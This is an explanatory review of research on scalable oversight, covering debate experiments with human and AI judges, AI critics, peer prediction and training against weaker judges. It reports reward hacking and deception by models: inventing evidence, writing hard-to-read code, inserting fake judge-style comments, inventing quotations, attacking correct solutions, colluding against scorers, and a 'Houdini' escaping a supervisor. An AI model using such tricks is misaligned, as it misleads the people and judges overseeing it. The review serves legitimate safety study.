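Suppose an AI system answers 90% of questions correctly, a second system argues against each answer, and judges are as accurate as in these experiments. The table shows how likely the first system's answer is to be right once the judge has decided.

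| Judge's accuracy | If the judge sides with the AI's answer | If the judge sides against it |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (Carro) | 92% | 87% |
| 70% (Rahman) | 95% | 79% |
| 84% (Michael) | 98% | 63% |
| 88% (Khan) | 99% | 55% |

Even with the best judges, an AI answer that lost the debate would be more likely right than wrong. A user who always followed the verdict would be right at most 88% of the time, less often than one who accepted every answer. The verdict is still useful for deciding which answers to check, because a losing answer in the last row is about 30 times as likely to be wrong as a winning one.

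### Rhetoric moves verdicts

A debater's style might mislead most judges in the same way, and then voting wouldn't correct the error. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested the effect of style on 369 people. Each person read one debate between two AIs about a detective story, without seeing the story, and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most debates, one AI used one of four rhetorical styles, such as jargon or extra length. That AI accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent person in others.

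The rhetoric moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. Estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The experiment is therefore evidence that the styles taken together affect verdicts, but it can't show which style matters most.

Judges reported biased argument almost as often in debates without it (49%) as in debates with it (55%). Only 30% of judges could identify which side had argued that way. Those who could were less likely to choose that side (48%, compared with 63% for the others), but they were no better at finding the culprit.

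The size of the effect is specific to this experiment, because the researchers picked arguments that were likely to work, and the opponent's replies stayed the same whether or not the other side used rhetoric. In a real debate, the opponent could tell the judge that a long speech had added nothing. That might reduce the effect, or it might give the judge one more claim to assess.

The judges also did badly in the debates without special rhetoric, where about 51% found the culprit. Of these judges, 71% sided with whoever spoke first. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage of speaking first. But they used only four stories, and in each one the same suspect's accuser always spoke first, so the first speakers may have had more convincing cases. In these debates, even the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Judges who based their verdict on physical evidence were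 right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Physical evidence may be a better guide, or it may just have happened to point to the culprit in these stories.

### Does debate help with an ability gap?

Judges were most accurate when they could see evidence they had reason to trust.

| Experiment | What judges could rely on | Without or before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
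| Michael and colleagues | Genuine quotations | About 50% | 84% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Cited sources and their own knowledge | 63% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Their own knowledge | 41% | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues | The debaters' accounts of a story | Not measured | 52% |

This pattern is what one would expect if debate helps mainly by bringing out facts, but it is weak evidence because the experiments differ in many other ways. For example, Michael's debaters were mostly trained students, and his judges could keep asking questions.

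The judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues again lacked information, even though the debaters had no hidden text and differed from the judges only in being more capable. The researchers say the questions were hard because the content was unfamiliar, and that they didn't need many steps of reasoning. Anyone can understand the claim that a country banned supersonic flights, for example, but the judges didn't have the information to assess such claims, and this time there were no genuine quotations to supply it. This should make people less hopeful about debate across ability gaps, where even a true and verified statement may not be enough.

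The debates about detective stories come closer to testing whether judges can evaluate reasoning. The researchers told both debaters to stick to the facts of the story, so they argued mainly about what those facts implied, and the judges were right about half the time. But nobody measured how well the same judges would have done after reading the story, and the debates may have left out clues they needed. The physics debates that Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 also required reasoning, and the two researchers couldn't find a way to counter a dishonest strategy that emerged in them.

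The case for debate is fairly good when the debaters can quote a source that the judge trusts. There is very little evidence from human judges about gaps in ability rather than information, and most of it is discouraging. A proper test would give judges everything the debaters have and enough time to read it, and use questions that the judges still get wrong. The child-memory study with the confounded interviews would be a good example, since mock jurors knew the relevant facts but didn't see why they mattered. One AI system could attack the study and another could defend it. Other judges would need to see the same two systems argue about a sound version of the study, to show whether the debate had taught people to recognise the flaw or only to distrust the study.

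## AI critics and weaker AI judges

Debate is one way an AI system can help a person judge an answer. The person could also question the system directly or ask a second system to list the answer's mistakes. A weaker AI system could also do the judging in the person's place. Researchers call these methods scalable oversight because they hope the methods will still work when the supervised systems are much more capable than their supervisors.

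### Between the novice and the expert

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed testing such methods by "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people. Researchers choose a task that the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The non-experts use the model to do the task as well as they can without expert help, and experts then mark the results. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get only sound medical advice out of a language model trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, along with a lot of outdated research and social media posts. If they succeed, the same method might work on tasks where no expert can mark the results.

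Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using questions with known answers in place of the experts. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about a long story that participants had only five minutes to consult. People who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had on their own. The results cover only four people per task, after the researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who had beaten the model unaided and so was not really a non-expert.

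People can get such a gain without judging any of the model's answers. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a person is sure of the answer to 30% of the questions. If she answers those herself and copies the model on the rest, she will score 79%, a gain of 9 points over the model. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy would gain her only 1.5 points. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Bowman's data and found signs of this strategy. On the exam questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right.

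Recchia and colleagues then asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, subjects they were unlikely to know. Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to a model, but they would have scored 75% by copying its original answers. The half who had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions the model had got wrong, but not significantly better overall.

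The researchers read 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model simply gave the right answer this time. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both. Like Socrates' questioning, these methods can't expose a model that is consistently wrong or lies carefully.

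More time and internet access didn't solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. They first saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and half of them also got its suggestions about what to look up. They scored 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Ten other people did the research without any AI and averaged 73%, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that the AI lowered anyone's score, but the two high scores suggest that a good non-expert researcher could answer most of these questions.

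### Critics that invent errors

An AI critic gives a person specific faults to check. Elasky and colleagues cite two early studies, by William Saunders and colleagues (2022) and Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024), in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. The critics also invented flaws. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that McAleese's critic, CriticGPT, did better than individual people, but that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

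Invented flaws matter most when the answers are usually right. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and a critic finds a real flaw in 80% of the wrong answers but invents one in 30% of the right ones. It will object to 8 wrong answers and 27 right ones, so someone who believed every objection would mostly reject right answers. A more cautious critic might find flaws in only half the wrong answers and invent them in 5% of the right ones. It would object to about five wrong answers and five right ones. The person still has to tell real flaws from invented ones, though checking one alleged flaw may be easier than checking a whole answer.

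A persuasive critic may also stop people from checking. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Jain and colleagues tested which kinds of help have this effect. Their raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker that could search the web judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But people did better than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so the researchers showed people different parts of its work on those sentences.

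The fact-checker's search results, with quotations from the sources, helped raters most. Raters who saw this evidence but not the fact-checker's verdict were right 79.3% of the time when the verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing cases, as in a one-round debate, neither helped nor hurt.

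The researchers reached 91.3% accuracy, better than the fact-checker alone, by using the fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and otherwise the majority vote of raters who were shown evidence. But when they returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than unaided raters. A company that tested an assistant once and kept using it could therefore end up making its raters less accurate.

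If a critique is too hard to judge, another critic could criticise it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on maths questions from China's university entrance exam that were too hard for most participants.

| What people saw | With Qwen2.5-7B | With Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Two AI answers | 53.1% | 68.8% |
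| Also two AI critiques of the answers | 56.3% | 70.3% |
| Also two AI critiques of the critiques | 54.7% | 65.6% |

Most of the gain came from seeing the answers. If there were 64 questions, as in the researchers' other experiments, the first critiques helped people get only one or two more right, and the next level of criticism led them to get one to three fewer right. These results give little support to the hope that each further level of criticism is easier to judge.

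### Weaker models as judges

AI judges are much cheaper than people, so researchers can test more methods. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on tasks including maths, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers randomly assigned the consultant to defend the right or wrong answer. But a real adviser would usually defend an answer it had chosen itself, a setup called open consultancy. Recchia and colleagues report that the judges in Kenton's study were not consistently more accurate with debate than with open consultancy. Debate made them more accurate when the stronger model's own answer was wrong and less accurate when it was right.

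In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debate against open consultancy on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. The judges saw the full problem and the proposed solution, so the debaters had no hidden text to quote. This setup comes closer to an ability gap than most of the human experiments did. Most AI judges in the experiments by Carro and colleagues probably knew the facts already, whereas one judge in this study could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself.

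One copy of a stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed, and both then argued for their views over two rounds. A weaker model, the judge, decided whether the solution was right. In consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepts 90 of 100 right answers and 70 of 100 wrong ones scores 0.69 for the right answers and 0.43 for the wrong ones, an average of 0.56. The table gives the gain from debate in hundredths. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the solution itself, in a sample of cases where its verdict was correct.

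| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

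The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. The first gain fell to 7.3 when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions.

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. First, the critic must be better than a judge that sees only the solution at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the last two pairings, it was no better. The critics in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone wasn't enough. Second, the judge must treat the criticism as a claim to check. The judges in the last two pairings tended to summarise the criticism as if it were testimony.

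The evidence for the first condition is convincing. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with a copy of the debaters' own model, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 3.3, because the new judge already did well without a critic. The second condition is harder to assess, because both conditions failed in the same two pairings. A judge that blindly copied a better critic would also improve, so we can't conclude from the experiment that checking was necessary. Checking would matter more if the critic were trying to mislead the judge, but these critics were free to agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win.

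A single critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening agreed with judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. The next table shows the changes, in percentage points, from judges who saw only the solution to judges who also saw one critique.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
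|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | +1.8 | −35.0 | +36.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +12.3 | −20.5 | +32.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | +33.3 | +8.5 | +24.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | +0.9 | +4.5 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | −0.6 | +4.0 |

The critique mostly stopped the Qwen and Gemini judges from accepting wrong answers. Opus 4.5 had been too strict, and the critique mostly led it to accept correct answers.

These are the best results so far for judges with the same information as the debaters but less ability. They come from only five pairings, on tasks where a program can check the solution. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics could also expose a hidden assumption in a research proposal, but they haven't tested this.

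### How far apart can they be?

A critic is most useful when it is more capable than the judge, but a judge who is too far behind may be unable to check what it says. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly supervision fails as the capability gap grows. They had models play four games in which a "Guard" supervises and a "Houdini" tries to get past it. In Debate, the Guard is the judge. In Mafia, the Guards are villagers looking for a killer among them. In the other two games, the Guard tries to find malicious code or stop a simulated AI from escaping.

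They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating for a game is E_G and Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard 400 points behind therefore wins one game in 11, or about 9%. General ability has its own Elo rating, based on people's votes on which of two models gave the better answer. Engels and colleagues fitted curves showing how skill at each game rises with general ability, then estimated how often supervision would succeed against a Houdini with a general rating 400 points above the Guard's.

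| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Malicious code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the safest game, partly because its judge chooses between only two answers and would be right half the time by guessing. At this gap, the judge is only 1.7 percentage points better than chance. As the gap widens further, Debate's success rate levels off at about 50%, which is no better than guessing but still several times higher than in the other games.

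The 400-point figures are also extrapolations, since the models' general ratings ranged only from 1103 to 1377. Within that range, better judges won more debates on most sets of questions, and better debaters did not fool judges more often. This is encouraging, but Recchia and colleagues point out that better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

The estimates already allow for supervision in stages, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Suppose skill at a game rises point for point with general ability, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. The table shows the chance of successfully supervising a model whose general rating is 800 points higher.

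| Stages | Guard's lead at each stage | Chance of winning each stage | Chance of winning all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | +200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | +300 | 85% | 27% |

The best plan here fails two times in three. Smaller steps are easier, but more of them are needed, and one failure is enough to let an untrustworthy model become the next supervisor.

### Scoring answers by what they predict

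Peer prediction avoids asking the weaker model which answer is right. Economists developed it to get honest reports from people when nobody can check them. In January 2026, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several strong models answer the same question. A weak model, confusingly called the "expert", estimates how likely one of them is to give the answer it gave, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The model whose answer it read earns

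log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

Suppose the weak model first gives the other answer a 10% chance. If reading an honest solution raises this to 40%, four times as high, that solution scores log 4, or about 1.4. If reading a misleading solution lowers it to 5%, that solution scores log ½, or about −0.7. The weak model doesn't have to solve the problem, only recognize when one solution makes another more likely.

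Qiu and colleagues cite a theorem that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. In that case, no model can expect to gain by lying when the others are honest, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. They also prove that honesty remains approximately the best strategy when models start with different beliefs, as long as there are enough models and their beliefs come from the same population.

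To test the method, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (a measure of its size) to give deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Retraining it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the scores came from a model about one-sixtieth its size. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

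In other tests, direct AI judges did worse than guessing at spotting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked with size gaps of more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak model relies more on the answer it reads because it can't work out the solution itself. A misleading answer would therefore do more damage to its predictions and earn a lower score.

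The method is much less reliable for single answers. In one set of tests, the honest model outscored its deceptive counterpart on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models used. The method also works better in some subjects than others. Models' average scores correlated strongly with their accuracy across mathematical topics (0.80), but not in the humanities (0.02), and the correlation was negative for general knowledge (−0.56), where higher scores went with lower accuracy.

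The theorems assume that models don't collude. When at least two of the four models in a group were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter scorer rewarded the deceptive ones. A much smaller scorer usually still favoured honesty, but the researchers have no guarantee against collusion.

Even without collusion, the method rewards honest answers, which may still be false. If most of the models had learned the same popular mistake about history, a model that repeated it would score well because its answer would help predict the others. Goldman's novice has the same problem with experts who all learned from one teacher.

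## Answers trained to win the judge's approval

An expert witness who testifies in dozens of trials can notice which explanations juries like and use them again. AI developers set up a similar process when they have a judge score a model's answers, then train the model to give more answers like the ones that scored well. A judge who can tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well today may do worse once the witness or model has adapted to what the judge approves.

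### Picking the best-scored answer

A developer can also use a judge's scores without training anything, by having the model write several answers and showing the user the one with the highest score. A small model shows what this achieves. Suppose that

score = quality + error

where the error is the part of the score due to persuasiveness, and is independent of quality. If quality and error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best-scored of 16 answers will on average score about 25 points above the mean. Only half of that gain, 12.5 points, is a gain in quality. The other half is persuasiveness, because an answer can come first by being good, by being convincing or by being a bit of both.

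Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. The share of the gain that is real is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation of the error were 20 points instead of 10, only a fifth of the gain would be real. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, works through the case where the two vary equally.

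In this model, the selected answer's score overstates its quality, but selection doesn't make answers worse. The best-scored of 1,000 answers would be about 23 points better than average, almost twice the gain from choosing among 16. But this depends on extreme errors being very rare, as they are in a bell curve. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa prove in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extremely good answers, choosing the best-scored of a very large number of answers gives no gain in quality.

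Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 200 points to its score. The trick will rarely appear among 16 answers but almost certainly will among 5,000, and the winner from the larger set will be the highest-scoring of the few answers that have it. The winner's quality will be only about 8 points above average, so the developer would have done better to choose from 16.

### How training differs from selection

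A developer who selects among a model's answers can only pick from those it would have given anyway, but training changes which answers the model gives. Suppose a trick combines three habits that each appear independently in one answer in 100. All three appear together in one answer in a million, so a developer choosing among 20 answers will almost never see the trick. But if each habit raises the score a little by itself, training can make all three common, and soon the model uses the trick all the time.

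In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant distinguishes several ways a measure can stop working when people rely on it. Height correlates with basketball ability, so a coach who picks tall players will get better players on average, though not the very best. Garrabrant considers this selection problem the most benign. If the players know what the coach wants, they can also lie about their height, which destroys the connection between the measure and the goal.

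Training can also make the judge's error depend on quality. An AI model that earns more points by inventing a statistic than by admitting doubt will invent the statistic, making its answer more convincing but worse. Quality can then fall below its starting level, which can't happen in Thomas and Kwa's model when the error is independent of quality.

Gao and colleagues measured how answer quality changes in practice, using one large model in place of a human judge and training smaller models to predict its scores. They then optimised a language model's answers to score well with the smaller models. As they did so, the large model's scores for those answers first rose and then fell. Independent, bell-shaped errors in the smaller models' predictions can't explain that fall.

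However, training wasn't clearly worse than selection in their experiment. The two methods gave fairly similar results at the same predicted score, and training reached a higher peak. Training can find errors that selection can't, but it can also find better answers.

### Training on human ratings

The standard way to train a language model on people's opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a sample of the model's answers. They are too slow to rate every answer, so a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. No step requires anyone to know the right answers. If people consistently overrate some kind of wrong answer, the language model can score highly by giving it.

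In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks to test directly, for the first time, whether this training makes a model better at misleading people.

- In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for it. The 35 evaluators had three minutes with the story and the argument.
- In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. The 10 evaluators, all students with programming experience, had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could write their own tests and run them.

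The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one that had learned from people's ratings of similar arguments and one that had learned from a public website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests, so they instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

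| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After | Wrong verdicts, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, chatbot comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training raised the share of answers that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly raised the share that were correct. In the first row, evaluators were less accurate than random guessing. The false acceptance figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they aren't affected by changes in which questions it got wrong.

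The untrained reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. The trained model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and its wrong programs could pass all of those. One of these programs passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but it was much easier to recognize as wrong.

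Wen and colleagues also trained models by directly rewarding correct answers. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the problem came from what the training rewarded, not the training method.

### Stories with the answers cut off

A later re-examination of the code makes the reading results much harder to interpret. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the program cut the stories so short before giving them to the model that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the stories at all. The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that this followed earlier work in which human judges couldn't see the whole story either, but those judges had other information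 to go on.

When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. In the selection model, this means quality could hardly vary, so nearly all of any gain in score had to come from the error. A model can learn to write confident answers even when it lacks most of the knowledge it needs.

They then used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full stories to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, it learned little, but the original problem didn't return. So the cuts alone don't explain the first result, though they explain why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly.

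This replication covered only one of the three rows in the table, and no people judged the answers. The programming task had a milder version of the fault, since the program cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong this effect is in ordinary training. That seems right. The evaluators, who could read the full stories, did accept more wrong answers, but they were judging a model that had little chance of earning approval honestly.

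Other evidence on such training is mixed. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that it raised the share of a model's answers that got the top rating to more than 80%, but also led the model to use more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no significant effect of preference training on a different kind of dishonesty, in which a model seems to comply with a harmful request but deliberately gives a useless answer. That comparison involved only a handful of models, so it could easily have missed an effect.

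### More persuasive and less accurate

Persuasion can also be the explicit aim. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK each talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, mostly with an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals. They couldn't measure discrimination, because most political positions aren't simply right or wrong, but they could measure whether persuasive models' claims were accurate.

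One of their methods was the kind of selection described above. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the AI system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

| Change | Effect on opinions (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
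| Picking the most persuasive reply (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Picking replies worked less well for commercial models such as GPT-4.5, perhaps because their replies varied less. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size and to differ only in OpenAI's later training. OpenAI hasn't said what that training was, so the last row can't show which part of it made the model both more persuasive and less accurate.

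The researchers also told models to use various persuasive strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to people's moral values. Giving lots of facts and evidence worked best, but 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate with that instruction, compared with 78% under the others. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. Such a system would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or six to seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim on average.

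Being false doesn't seem to have made claims more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended on the total number of claims, and models that made more claims also got more wrong. This is only slightly reassuring for the listener, because it means a false claim was about as persuasive as a true one.

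In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, by contrast, telling GPT-4o to be accurate made its case for a conspiracy theory much less persuasive. This may be because plenty of facts support either side of a political issue, but few support a false theory.

### Training with a critic

If a model learns to exploit a judge's mistakes, a critic that points them out might prevent this. Critics can help AI judges even without training, but during training the solver has thousands of chances to find what the judge misses. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether critics help during training, using maths problems like those in American school competitions.

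The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used a weaker one, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge, which stayed the same throughout, could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. This was slightly more than the model being trained could solve at the start, but that model soon overtook the judge. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. They compared three kinds of training.

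1. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and earned the share of eight verdicts in which the judge accepted it.
2. In debate, a second copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge decided. The critic earned whatever the solver didn't, so if six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both roles contributed to training the same model.
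3. In the comparison run, the model earned a point only if its final answer was actually right. This showed roughly how much it could learn with a perfect judge.

The judge's reliability was measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A judge who accepts 90 of 100 right answers and 70 of 100 wrong ones scores 0.25.

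In the baseline, the judge became steadily less reliable. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

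The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the true answers, a gain of only 2 percentage points. The researchers say their statistics overstate how certain this gain is, because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task where nobody knows the right answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so doesn't know when to stop training.

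Without a critic, the solver learned some crude tricks. It inserted comments written to look like the judge's own, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

These tricks worked on new problems too. When the model trained on the true answers, its reward was much higher on problems it had practised than on new ones. The gap was much smaller when it trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific to the problem. If so, persuading the judge is easier to learn than solving the problems.

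Two simpler remedies made things worse. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to faster reward hacking. Asking the solver to write in short, numbered steps made accuracy peak lower and then fall more steeply.

### The critic's own tricks

The critic, too, learned to win, sometimes without finding mistakes. Before the researchers limited its criticisms to 50, 100 or 150 words, it soon won on almost every problem by writing long ones. They think that without such restrictions, debate training will by default produce critics that exploit the judge. But a short limit prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

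Even with the limit, the critic stopped confirming correct solutions, although its instructions told it to. It got more reward for quibbling, for instance about whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. Rewards also overrode the solver's instructions. When the researchers told it to give wrong answers, training still made it about as accurate as before.

They also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting the verdict to 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, and the model became nearly as accurate as it did with the stronger judge and no reply.

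In another test, the researchers used the true answers to train the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. A critic can thus identify a wrong solution and still fail to convince a weaker judge that it is wrong.

### When the judge rejects right answers

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result from a similar experiment in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained a solver and a critic on maths problems with a fixed, weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic. But the judge became much less reliable, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

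The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the two-round version, it would first write that a solution appeared correct, then call it wrong in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

The solver could improve while its judge got worse because what a solver can learn depends on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones, not on how often the judge is correct overall. Suppose 90% of the solutions are right, and the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct only 27.5% of the time, but the solver is still four times as likely to win with a right answer as with a wrong one. A judge that accepts 95% of both would be correct 86% of the time, but the solver would learn nothing from its verdicts.

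Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game for the harsh criticism. The critic always gained when the judge rejected a solution, and it always had the last word. But Kenton's main experiment had both features and the judge's performance did not deteriorate, so other differences must have mattered.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | Similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B |
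| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Hard for the model at the start | Mostly within its ability |
| Length of criticism | At most 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, several times longer |
| Evidence | Three baseline runs and four with a critic | One run of each kind |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise how hard the problems are. They think Wells's model could already solve most of its problems, and that Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning for this reason. When most solutions are right, a critic has few real mistakes to find and must attack correct work to win often. The word limit probably mattered as well, since Kenton's critic also came to dominate the game without one. A better judge seems to reduce the problem but not solve it. When Wells and colleagues used a copy of the debaters' own model as the judge, it also began to reject correct solutions, but more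 slowly and less often.

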